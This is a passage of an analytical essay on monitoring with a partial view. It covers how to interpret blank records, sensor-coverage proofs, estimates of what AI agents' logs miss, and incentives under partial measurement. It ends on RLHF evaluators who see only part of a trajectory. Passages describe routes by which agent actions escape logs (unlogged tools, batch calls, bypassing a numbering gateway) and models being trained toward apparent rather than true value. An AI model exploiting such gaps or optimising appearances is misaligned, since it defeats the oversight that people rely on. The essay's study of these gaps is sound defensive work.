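Some facts never reach a monitor's log, however long anyone waits. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) considers a monitor that watches several processes sharing a computer's memory and can log only the steps that touch that memory. If one operation ends and another begins between two logged steps, the log is the same whichever happened first. More precise logging would not help, because these moments "cannot appear in any log, no matter how ideal". Connexx's clock had a comparable problem with start-up time.

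Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking programs while they run, compares four systems in which an observer cannot see errors directly. In all four, a run without errors shows the signal $p$ at every step. They differ in what follows an error:

| What the observer sees in a run with an error | Can the observer learn of the error? |
|---|---|
| $p$ at every step | Never |
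| A new signal, $r$, two steps after the error | Yes, after two steps |
| $r$ at some later point, with no limit on the delay | Yes, eventually |
| Nothing at the step where the error occurs, then $p$ again | Yes, immediately |

Under Bollig's definition, a monitor outputs true or false only if that verdict holds in every run that fits what it has observed, and otherwise outputs "?". The system that goes blank for one step gets a definite verdict because a run without errors never produces a blank.

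### When silence is evidence

Most monitors are less clear-cut. How much a blank shows depends on two numbers: the probability $q$ that the work was done, judged before looking at the record, and the detection probability $d$. If the monitor never records work that did not happen, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{done} \mid \text{no record}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the work was done and the monitor missed it. The denominator adds the chance that there was no work to record, which gives the total chance of a blank.

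Take 100 agents, 80 of which ran the tests, so that $q = 0.8$. The other 20 always leave a blank.

| Detection probability $d$ | Ran the tests, recorded | Ran the tests, blank | Did not run the tests, blank | Chance that an agent with a blank ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76 | 4 | 20 | 4/24 = 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 64 | 20 | 64/84 = 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80/100 = 0.80 |

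After a blank, the odds that the work was done are $1-d$ times what they were before. The odds start at 4 to 1. They fall to 1 to 5 when $d = 0.95$ and to 3.2 to 1 when $d = 0.2$, and they don't change when $d = 0$.

Zero-scoring is therefore usually correct when coverage is high. At $d = 0.95$, it is correct for 20 of the 24 agents with blanks, but at $d = 0.2$ it is correct for only 20 of 84. In a coverage gap it has no basis, because the blank would be there whatever the agent did.

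A missing record is weaker evidence of missed work when almost everybody does the work, even if the monitor has high coverage. In the clinic, 95% of booked sessions take place. Suppose a sensor in the room registers 95% of those sessions. Out of 1,000 bookings, about 48 sessions take place without a record and 50 don't take place, so a manager who scored every blank as a missed session would be wrong about half the time.

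Some monitors record work that did not happen, as when a stuck key registers as typing. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the general formula, which multiplies $1-q$ by $1-f$, where $f$ is the chance of a false record. If $f$ is as high as $d$, a blank is equally likely whether or not the work was done, so it is not evidence for either. With $q = 0.8$, $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.5$, the chance that the work was done despite a blank is 29%, compared with 17% when there are no false records.

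Search teams use the same arithmetic to decide where to look next. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ships listened for the beacons on its two flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they later included that result in a map of where the wreck might be. They multiplied each location's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. They put the probability of detecting a wreck within range of the ships at 0.77, allowing for the chance that the crash had destroyed the beacons. Each location in range therefore kept 23% of its previous probability before rescaling.

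In April 2011, searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators tested a recovered beacon, which gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Both beacons had probably failed, so the chance of detecting them was about zero and the silence was not evidence against that area. Stone and colleagues had suspected this and drawn a second map that assumed the beacons were dead. That map gave the wreck's location a high probability.

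Stone and colleagues had been more cautious about an earlier failure to detect anything. Aircraft and ships had found no debris for almost six days after the crash, which seemed implausible if the search was working, so they assumed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that a joint calculation would have treated the beacons' silence as evidence about whether they were working as well as about the wreck's location.

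The same calculation works for an agent's log. Suppose there is a 30% chance that logging is down, and that otherwise $d = 0.95$. With $q = 0.8$, a single blank raises the chance of a logging failure from 30% to 64%, and the chance that the agent ran the tests is still 57%, compared with 80% before. These results are only as accurate as the value of $d$, and estimating $d$ is a separate problem.

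American evidence law has a similar idea, without the numbers. Under a rule in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, testimony that a diligent search found no public record can help prove that something did not happen, if a public office regularly kept records of that kind. U.S. Code (2011) has a similar rule for records of businesses and other organisations. North Carolina's version, in UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records*, makes an exception when circumstances suggest the records are untrustworthy.

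Requiring regular record-keeping roughly means requiring $d$ to be high, and requiring a diligent search guards against overlooking a record that exists. These rules concern whether a court may consider the absence of a record, not how much that absence proves.

### What background knowledge can add

At $d = 0$, the formula still gives 0.8, which is the prior. Someone could therefore object that a coverage gap does little harm, because if most agents run the tests, it is reasonable to assume that this one did.

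A partial view is enough for some purposes. A clinic that only needs a rough count of last month's sessions can estimate it as 95% of its bookings. The total will be close, even though the clinic won't know which sessions took place.

An accurate rate for the group does not show whether a particular agent ran the tests. Each of the 100 agents with a blank in a coverage gap gets the same 0.8 probability of having run them, although 80 did and 20 did not. Giving every agent credit produces 20 errors and giving none credit produces 80, but neither policy identifies which agents skipped the tests.

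Philosophers of law have argued about a case with the same number. In the version in *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, a bus hits a pedestrian on a route with 100 buses, 80 from the Blue Bus company and 20 from the Red Bus company. The only witness could not tell which company's bus it was. The probability that it was a Blue Bus is 0.8, but the usual view is that this is not enough to hold Blue Bus liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes such puzzles as a key challenge to using probability to decide legal cases.

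The usual view is harder to defend than it may seem. If the two fleets were the same size, relying on a witness who identified colours correctly 80% of the time would carry the same risk of error, and courts do hear fallible witnesses. So the risk of error alone cannot justify the objection to the fleet figures.

A better reason is that the witness would probably have given a different answer if a red bus had hit the pedestrian, whereas the fleet figures would still be 80 and 20. Likewise, the agent gets 0.8 whether it runs the tests or skips them. The 0.8 is therefore a poor reason to say that this agent did or did not do the work, though it is a reasonable number to bet on.

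A narrower comparison group gives a better estimate. If this particular agent ran the tests on 97 of its last 100 tasks, 0.97 is a better prior than 0.8. But using it still assumes that today is typical. The same assumption led timekeeping software to deduct lunch breaks from people who had worked through them.

Information from outside the log can support a finding about a particular case if it depends on what happened in that case. The clinic's calendar shows the same booking whether or not the client turned up, so it supports only a prior expectation about the session. A client's signature at reception normally exists only if the client came, so it can support a finding that the client attended, but not one about how long the counsellor worked.

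## Whether a monitor can find out what it is missing

The formula for interpreting a blank requires the monitor's detection probability, which the monitor cannot work out from its own record. Mahran shows that the same-record limit applies to a monitor's reports about itself as well as to its verdicts. A monitor lists the same blind spots in any two situations it confuses, so the list cannot show that the situations differ.

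If someone asks the judge that reads the billing agent's log whether the log is missing anything, it gives the same answer whether or not the agent ran the tests on the other server, because nothing in the log marks where a test run would have been. The judge may well answer that some test runs could be missing, but that would be a sensible guess based on general knowledge of software.

Mahran's result applies when the monitor encounters the situations it confuses one at a time. A description of both together is a third input, which the monitor may handle correctly. If an engineer told the judge that tests run on another server and never reach this log, the judge could report the gap correctly, but the engineer would have to know about the gap first. Mahran concludes that an agent can learn of a blind spot only from another agent that can distinguish the situations the first one confuses.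 The test server's administrator could fill that role, but a second copy of the judge couldn't because it would confuse the same situations.

A false claim that a monitor has no such gap is easier to expose. Someone who knows which agents ran the tests can give the monitor one log from an agent that ran them and one from an agent that didn't, then check whether its verdicts differ.

For sensors in a field, the outside fact that reveals a gap can be as simple as where they stand.

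### When the sensors' positions are known

Engineers who scatter wireless sensors through a forest to detect fires need to know whether a fire could start out of range of all of them. This is called the coverage problem. In its simplest version, a sensor detects everything within a fixed distance, its sensing radius, and nothing beyond it. Each sensor covers a disc, and the question is whether the discs together cover the whole forest.

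Sensors break, so having only one in range of each point may not be enough. In *The Coverage Problem in a Wireless Sensor Network*, Huang and Tseng (2005) call an area $k$-covered if every point in it is within range of at least $k$ sensors. With $k = 2$, every point stays in range if one sensor fails. Locating a moving object by triangulation requires $k = 3$.

Nobody can check every point, and overlapping discs can cut the area into a very large number of pieces. Huang and Tseng's method checks only the edges of the discs, because the number of sensors in range changes only where somebody walking through the area would cross an edge. They prove that the area is $k$-covered exactly when, for each sensor, at least $k$ other sensors cover every point on the edge of its disc. (Edges outside the area don't count, and no two sensors may stand in the same place.)

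*Coverage Problems in Wireless Ad-hoc Sensor Networks*, by Meguerdichian, Koushanfar and colleagues, considers how close an intruder must come to a sensor in the worst case, when the intruder crosses the field trying to stay as far from the sensors as possible. The later journal version, *Worst and Best-Case Coverage in Sensor Networks*, by Megerian, Koushanfar and colleagues, defines the breach of a path as its smallest distance to any sensor. A maximal breach path makes this distance as large as possible.

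For example, two sensors face each other across a corridor ten metres wide. An intruder who walks down the middle passes five metres from each. No other route stays farther from the nearest sensor, so the maximal breach is five metres. Sensors with a range of six metres would detect anyone who passed, but a range of four metres would leave a two-metre gap down the middle. A third sensor halfway between the two would cut the maximal breach to 2.5 metres.

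In a field with hundreds of sensors, a computer has to find the path. Meguerdichian and colleagues' algorithm starts by drawing the lines that run midway between neighbouring sensors, because no other route keeps an intruder farther from the sensors. It labels each segment with its smallest distance to a sensor. Then it picks a threshold, ignores every segment with a smaller label, and checks whether a route across the field remains. It raises the threshold if one does and lowers it if not, until it has narrowed down the largest threshold that leaves a route open.

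Sensors can cover most of a field and still leave a route across it unwatched. Similarly, an agent with ten logged tools and one unlogged tool can avoid being logged if the unlogged tool can do the same jobs as the others.

The algorithm needs the position of every sensor. Meguerdichian and colleagues point out that not knowing even one may make the answer wrong.

### Certifying coverage without positions

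In *Coordinate-free Coverage in Sensor Networks with Controlled Boundaries via Homology*, de Silva and Ghrist show how to prove that sensors cover a region even when nobody knows where the sensors are, for example because an aircraft dropped them. Their test needs no distances or directions. Each sensor reports only which other sensors' radio signals it receives and whether it is on the boundary.

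The test assumes the following:

- Each sensor broadcasts an ID, and every sensor within the signal radius $r_b$ receives it.
- Each sensor covers a disc of radius $r_c$, where $r_c \geq r_b/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\,r_b$.
- The region is flat and in one piece, and its boundary is a single loop of straight segments with a "fence" sensor at every corner.
- Each fence sensor knows its two neighbours on the boundary and is within signal range of both.

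The test then has four steps:

1. Draw a line between every two sensors that receive each other's signals.
2. Fill in a triangle wherever three sensors all receive one another's signals. The filled-in network is the Rips complex. (It also has higher-dimensional pieces for larger groups, which this test does not need.)
3. Look for a combination of triangles that fills in the fence. Where two triangles meet along an inside edge, the edge cancels, and only the loop of fence sensors should remain.
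4. If such a combination exists, conclude that the discs cover the whole region.

The condition on the sensing radius makes step 2 safe. The largest triangle that three such sensors can form has sides of length $r_b$, and its centre is $r_b/\sqrt{3}$ from each corner. All three sensors reach that far, so their discs meet at the centre and leave no hole inside the triangle. De Silva and Ghrist prove that the discs cover every other filled triangle too.

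Step 3 is linear algebra. A computer solves for a weight on each triangle so that the weights cancel along every inside edge but not along the fence. In topological terms, it looks for an element of the relative homology group $H_2(R, F)$ with a nonzero boundary, where $R$ is the Rips complex and $F$ is the fence.

The argument for step 4 is by contradiction. If some point in the region were outside every disc, no filled triangle could contain it, because the discs cover every filled triangle. But the triangles form a sheet attached to the fence all the way round, like the skin of a drum, and such a sheet must pass over every point inside.

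In one example of the test, a square with ten-metre sides has a fence sensor at each corner. Signals reach ten metres, so neighbouring sensors receive each other's signals but opposite sensors, 14.1 metres apart, don't.

| Sensors | Sensing radius | Triangles | Do the discs cover the square? | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners and the centre | 6 m | Four, which fill the fence | Yes | Coverage proved |
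| Four corners | 6 m | None | No, the centre is 7.1 m from every corner | Inconclusive |
| Four corners | 8 m | None | Yes | Inconclusive |

The last two rows have the same signals but different answers, which is the same-record limit again. A second paper, *Coverage in sensor networks via persistent homology* (de Silva and Ghrist, 2007), states that failure of such a criterion "does not imply failure of coverage", so a manager who treated an inconclusive result as a hole would be zero-scoring the sensors.

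An inconclusive result can still be useful, because it can show which sensors to adjust. De Silva and Ghrist prove that if no triangles fill a loop of four sensors, raising their sensing radius to $r_b/\sqrt{2}$ closes any hole inside. In the square, that is 7.1 metres, the distance from a corner to the centre. The test can also be inconclusive when the sensing radius is at its minimum and the discs cover the region. In de Silva and Ghrist's example, moving the sensors slightly would open a hole, so the inconclusive result is a reasonable warning.

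A wrong assumption about the sensing radius is more dangerous because it can produce a false proof of coverage. Suppose three sensors stand ten metres apart and have a sensing radius of only 5.2 metres. Each pair of discs overlaps, but the centre of the triangle is 5.8 metres from all three sensors, which leaves a small hole that the test counts as covered. *Adaptive tracking of representative cycles in regular and zigzag persistent homology* (2014) treats holes of this kind as too small to matter. Yan, Vergne and colleagues (2013), in *Homology-based Distributed Coverage Hole Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, measure how much of the area lies in undiscovered holes and find that it depends on the ratio of the signal radius to the sensing radius. A hole of a few square metres is probably acceptable when monitoring a forest, but a gap of one command in an agent's log could hide the deletion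 of a database.

The fence is the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice, and the 2007 paper relaxes it. Sensors only need to detect when the boundary is near, and they receive signals as strong or weak depending on distance. With the strong signals alone, the triangles can appear to fill the fence even though the discs don't cover the region. The test therefore accepts a filling only if it persists when the weak signals are added. Under this weaker assumption, the proof no longer guarantees coverage of a strip along the boundary.

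In both versions, somebody has to measure the sensing radius and establish that the region has the right kind of boundary, because these assumptions don't come from what the sensors detect.

### Estimating how often a monitor misses things

The sensors in these proofs always detect what is in range. Real monitors often detect it only some of the time, in which case the useful number is the probability of detection.

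Ecologists estimate how often they miss a species by visiting the same sites repeatedly. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) uses records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads for three minutes after sundown at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore. A silent visit could mean that no toads lived there or that the toads were quiet. But at sites where volunteers heard toads on some visits and not on others, the toads were evidently there all along, so the silent visits show how often a visit misses them.

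Let $\psi$ be the probability that the species lives at a site and $p$ the probability that one visit detects it if it does. Suppose volunteers make five visits to a site and hear toads on the second and fourth. The probability of that history, 01010, is

$$\psi(1-p)\,p\,(1-p)\,p\,(1-p).$$

The probability of five silent visits, 00000, is

$$\psi(1-p)^5 + (1-\psi).$$

The first term is the chance that toads live there but went undetected on all five visits, and the second is the chance that there are no toads. MacKenzie and colleagues multiply such expressions for all the sites and find the values of $\psi$ and $p$ that make the observed histories most likely. In their model, $p$ can also depend on conditions such as temperature.

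Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites (34%), and the model estimated that toads lived at 49%. That estimate is rough because there were so few sites (its standard error is about 13 percentage points). The volunteers heard spring peepers, a small frog, at 83% of sites, and the model's estimate was only slightly higher, at 85%, because volunteers seldom missed peepers on their visits.

If $p = 0.3$, five visits raise the chance of detecting a species that is present to 83%, so $d = 0.83$ for the five together. But if $p = 0$, as for a species that never walks past a camera, the probability of 00000 is $\psi + (1-\psi) = 1$ whatever $\psi$ is, so the model cannot estimate $\psi$. A very small $p$ is nearly as bad. MacKenzie and colleagues advise distrusting an estimate of $\psi$ close to 1 when $p$ is below 0.15 and there were fewer than seven visits.

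The method assumes that the species does not arrive or leave between visits and that nobody records it when it is absent. According to Miller et al. (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, researchers have paid less attention to these false detections.

Repeat visits would work for a lasting condition, such as whether a computer has a certain program installed, but not for a counselling session, which is over before anyone could check again. They also mislead when the monitor can detect some cases and not others. If half the agents run their tests in the terminal and half on a separate server, the estimate of $p$ comes entirely from the agents using the terminal. MacKenzie and colleagues' model will then count most of the blanks from the server as skipped tests. It can adjust for such differences only if the analyst has recorded what causes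 them.

A more direct method is to plant events and count how many the monitor records. An engineer could run the billing program's tests 50 times on the separate server and count the runs that appear in the log. If 45 appear, $d$ is about 90%. If none appear, $d$ is almost certainly below 6%, and the engineer should suspect a coverage gap. A clinic could do the same in an afternoon by asking two staff members to hold a mock session and then checking the activity score.

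Researchers have begun to adapt this idea to AI agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a test but does not run it. The tester would plant known violations, keep a complete reference record, and then delete fields or whole records. The tester would then count how often an auditor reached the correct verdict, which could be that the evidence does not settle the matter. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) plants faults that have different causes but leave identical visible telemetry (the automatic reports that software sends while it runs). A model that names a single cause in such a case has no evidence for choosing it over the others.

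Planted events reveal only the gaps that somebody thought to test. A manager who has forgotten that staff make phone calls won't plant one.

### Counting what two monitors both missed

Two monitors can provide an estimate of the total number of events without any planted events, because each one's record can be used to test the other. Suppose one monitor records 60 events and another records 50, with 30 events in both records. The first monitor caught 30 of the second's 50 events, or 60%. If the first monitor caught 60% of all events, and it recorded 60, then there were 100 in total.

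| | Second monitor recorded it | Second monitor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor recorded it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| First monitor missed it | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two records together contain 80 different events, so both monitors missed about 20. In general, if the monitors record $n_1$ and $n_2$ events with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

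$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. It is imprecise with numbers this small. A standard version that corrects for small counts gives an estimate of 99 events, with a 95% interval of about 84 to 115.

The estimate depends on matching events correctly between the two records. If the monitors label events differently and the analyst finds only 15 of the 30 matches, the estimate doubles to 200. It also depends on the monitors missing events independently, so that an event missing from one record is no more likely than other events to be missing from the second.

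The method can't account for events that fall in a coverage gap shared by both monitors. Suppose both monitors read only the keyboard, the 100 events are typed entries, and the counsellors also held 40 conversations, which neither monitor recorded. The counts are still 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 140. A third keyboard monitor wouldn't change this, and nothing in the numbers would make an analyst suspicious.

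Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents whose logs actually lost records. He replayed recorded sessions while a separate program kept the true count of actions. The software making the requests and the server receiving them each logged the activity as it happened. Each log passed through its own relay, and in each run Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from all the records.

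With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. The runs had between 316 and 353 actions, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so the overlap between them was of little use for estimating what both had missed.

Theodoro then used a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agent had worked on, plus any messages it had sent. If an agent changes a customer's address, the new address appears in the final state even if both logs were down at the time. This record omits anything the agent later undid or overwrote, but those gaps have little to do with outages. When Theodoro compared the final state with the two logs combined, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, and the typical error was about four actions.

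This is good evidence that the method can work, although it comes from one test system. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of technical faults, many apparently caused by the laptop going to sleep or running low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

His earlier experiments, which simulated the losses, show that the estimate can go wrong without warning. In one, the agent had a tool that ran many actions in a single call, and the logs recorded only the call. The agent sent 86% of its actions through that tool, and the interval contained the true count 76% of the time, compared with 95% in sessions without the tool. In another, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that were also missing from the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not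 have relied on its width to detect the problem.

Theodoro concludes that somebody has to review how the logs work before anyone relies on the estimate. The reviewer should check that records carry exact IDs, that at least two logs list every action individually, and that one record is of a different kind from the others. Most importantly, the actions the logs lose together must be as likely as any others to appear in that different record. Theodoro's software can check a written map of the logs for some of these problems, but not whether the map is accurate or includes every route an action could take.

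### Work has no floor plan

Sensor-coverage methods start from a region with a boundary. A building manager can get the floor plan before buying any sensors, and the plan shows every room where a fire could start. Most jobs have no such plan. A counsellor's job description may list sessions and notes, but it probably won't mention persuading a client in the car park to come back inside. An employer often learns that a task was part of the job only when somebody stops doing it.

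Physical sensors placed close together also cover the ground between them, but monitors of work don't cover what happens between the activities they record. A keyboard monitor and a microphone, for example, miss the thinking a counsellor does between talking and typing.

For software agents, the list of places a monitor would need to watch can be closer to complete. An agent acts through its tools, and whatever a program does to the files or network on its own computer goes through the operating system as a request called a system call. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that a conventional operating system can audit every system call, so a log of these calls should cover all of that activity.

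But a complete list of system calls may still leave out part of the work. *AgentSight* (2025) describes two kinds of monitoring tool with opposite gaps. Tools that trace events inside the agent's application miss what happens in other processes, such as a script the agent starts. Tools that record system calls capture the script's activity but not the agent's purpose, so they cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. For the billing agent, a system-call log would probably show a connection to the test server, but not which tests ran there or whether they passed.

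It isn't clear what unit of an agent's work a monitor should observe. *Towards an Agent Operating System* calls this unit "undefined" because a single call to the model is too small, a full trajectory is expensive to record, and comparing many trajectories takes more runs than an operator has in production. A failure may also appear long after its cause. For example, if an outdated memory from step 3 spoils step 18, a log of only the last ten steps would contain the failure but not its cause.

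The analogy with sensors is therefore strongest for an agent in a sealed environment, where the designer can list every route out. Even then, the list shows only where actions can happen, and someone has to decide which actions matter to the judgement.

### Measuring the coverage of agents' logs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure called the action coverage rate, which is the fraction of relevant actions, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, that appear in the record. A companion measure, record fidelity, is the fraction of the necessary details that the record keeps for each recorded action. If a log lists a database query without its text, the query counts towards coverage, but the missing text lowers fidelity.

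A monitor cannot calculate its coverage rate from its log alone, because the log does not show how many relevant actions there were in total. A log that contains 80 relevant actions covers 80% of them if there were 100, but 40% if there were 200. The total has to come from planted tasks, an estimate like Theodoro's, or a trusted counter that numbers each action as it happens.

A counter that numbers each action lets a monitor detect some gaps. If the log contains actions 1, 2 and 4, action 3 is missing. In Theodoro's simulations, an estimate based on these numbers did about as well as capture-recapture when the logs lost records one at a time, and its interval was narrower. But when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the interval contained the true count in only 0.2% of trials, because an action without a number leaves no break in the sequence.

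Protecting a log against tampering does not solve this problem either. In some logs, each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes. But as Theodoro points out, an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap in the chain. The chain can therefore be intact even if the log omits much of what the agent did.

Nian and colleagues also measure the share of an agent's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record includes. They acknowledge that this measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that left no record, and they call this an open problem. They suggest that agents' software could write one marker when each phase starts and another when it ends. A start marker without an end marker would then show that something is missing. If both markers are absent, the agent may have skipped the phase or the software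 may have failed to write them, and only a second record could show which.

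## How people and AI models adapt to a judge with a partial view

The calculations so far measure how well a monitor's verdict matches a fixed body of work. But workers who know what a monitor records can change how they spend the day, and training an AI model on a monitor's scores changes how the model behaves. A coverage gap therefore distorts the score and also gives the worker or model being judged a reason to do less of the unrecorded work.

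### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina had even given students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

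In the simplest version of the model, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a recorded task and $t_2$ into an unrecorded one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of recorded effort. Effort has a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, so the worker chooses $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximize $\alpha t_1 - C(t_1, t_2)$. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so the worker does some of both tasks even when $\alpha = 0$.

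At the worker's best choice, one more unit of recorded effort costs exactly what it pays, and one more unit of unrecorded effort costs nothing:

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0.$$

The subscripts mark the cost of a little more of each task. If the employer raises the rate slightly, both conditions must still hold, so

$$C_{11}\,dt_1 + C_{12}\,dt_2 = d\alpha, \qquad C_{12}\,dt_1 + C_{22}\,dt_2 = 0.$$

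Here $C_{12}$ is the amount by which more of one task raises the cost of doing more of the other. Solving the two equations gives

$$\frac{dt_1}{d\alpha} = \frac{C_{22}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}, \qquad \frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = \frac{-C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}.$$

The model assumes that extra effort gets steadily harder for the worker, which makes $C_{22}$ and the denominator positive. A higher rate therefore always increases the recorded work. If the tasks compete for the worker's time or energy ($C_{12} > 0$), a higher rate also reduces the unrecorded work.

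Suppose the counsellor spends $n$ hours a day on notes and $s$ hours with clients, at a personal cost in dollars of $10[(n-2)^2 + (s-5)^2 + (n-2)(s-5)]$. An hour of notes is worth $40 to the clinic, and an hour with a client is worth $120.

| Bonus per hour of notes | Hours of notes | Hours with clients | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 5 | $680 |
| $15 | 3 | 4.5 | $660 |
| $30 | 4 | 4 | $640 |

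With the $30 bonus, the counsellor works an hour longer and the keyboard monitor records twice as much activity, but the work is worth $40 less to the clinic, even before it pays the bonus. Each extra hour on notes means half an hour less with clients, so a bonus can help the clinic only if an hour with a client is worth less than two hours of notes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate for the general case:

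$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from a little more recorded and unrecorded work, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the measurement noise. The numerator is the value of the recorded work minus the value of the work it displaces. For the counsellor, the numerator is $40 - 120 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -20$, so the ideal rate is negative, which means charging the counsellor for notes. If the counsellor could avoid the charge by leaving some notes unrecorded, it would be pointless and the best rate would be zero. A more accurate keyboard sensor would not make the rate positive, because accuracy affects only the denominator.

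A bonus for recorded work can also help the unrecorded work. If good notes made the next session easier, $C_{12}$ would be negative, and paying for notes would increase the time spent with clients.

The case for flat pay is strongest when a worker can switch freely between tasks and the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into these. On a fixed wage, the builder will put in a certain amount of effort and divide it as requested, so the owner can ask for the best division. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, and any penalty for it would lead them to put in none. The fixed wage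 is therefore best, even if the builder does not mind risk.

This result depends on the builder being willing to do a reasonable amount of work for flat pay. If the builder would do nothing without a bonus, the owner would have to choose between bad work and none. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. The clinic could pay a typist by the page, for example. Dividing the job is harder for someone like Kraemer, who did part of it on paper.

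### A field test in five factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the model on 126 workers who did simple jobs, such as packing clocks and alarms, at five factories in Fujian, China. The factories already recorded how much each worker produced. But they inspected at most 5% of the products and did not trace defects to individuals, so workers who hurried and made mistakes had little risk of being caught.

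The researchers hired inspectors to check every product secretly and record who had made it. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the other half received one that only encouraged them to work hard. The two halves then swapped. The bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. Nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 produced 2,272 hourly observations.

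| Effect of the bonus, compared with the encouraging letter | All workers | Workers on flat hourly pay | Workers on piece rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +16.2% | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Defect rate | +72.4% | +97.0% | No significant change |

The workers on flat pay behaved as the model predicts, producing more and making more mistakes. The size of the increase in defects is less certain, because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects and the analysis replaced each of those zeros with a tiny number to take logarithms. Hong and colleagues report that the choice of number made little difference. In the unadjusted averages, workers made 1.2% of the possible mistakes in the rounds with the encouraging letter and 1.6% in the bonus rounds.

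The model predicts that quality will also fall for workers on piece rates, though by less, but the study found no significant fall. The published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports the same difference between the two groups. The bonus may have had little effect on workers on piece rates because they were already working close to their limit.

The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, without a significant change in defects. A model based only on pay can't explain this effect, because the letter offered no money. The effect lasted through the whole round and came almost entirely from workers on flat pay. They may have felt that they had their managers' attention.

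The bonus also increased output after subtracting defects. Suppose each product can have at most one defect, and a worker makes 100 products an hour without the bonus and 116 with it. At the unadjusted defect rates, the bonus adds 16 products and less than one defect an hour. The bonus would be a mistake for the factory only if a defect cost more than about 20 times what a product is worth. The study is good evidence that pay for recorded work can displace unrecorded work, but it doesn't show that these factories should have avoided bonuses. The case against a bonus is stronger for the counsellor, whose job is mostly unrecorded conversations.

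Earlier studies had found weaker effects, and Hong and colleagues suggest this is because the workers in them knew the employer could observe quality. They cite a study of referees for an economics journal who were paid to submit reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, did not get worse. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know who they were, got slightly shorter.

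### When an evaluator sees part of a trajectory

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs or trajectories, software learns to score them by predicting which ones people would prefer, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what scores highly. Flat pay has no direct equivalent in RLHF, because training changes a model only through differences in the scores.

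Earlier theory of RLHF assumed that the evaluator sees everything that happens. Lang and colleagues worked out what training produces when the evaluator sees only part of it. Their account has four pieces:

- $G(s)$ is the return, the true value to the evaluator of a trajectory $s$.
- $O(s)$ is what the evaluator observes of that trajectory, such as a log.
- $B(s' \mid o)$ is the evaluator's belief, the probability they give to trajectory $s'$ after observing $o$.
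- $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is the value that the trajectory appears to have, averaged over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The evaluator usually prefers the trajectory that appears better, and does so more reliably when the apparent difference is large. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what actually happened, so it learns the return the evaluator perceives, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true return, $G$.

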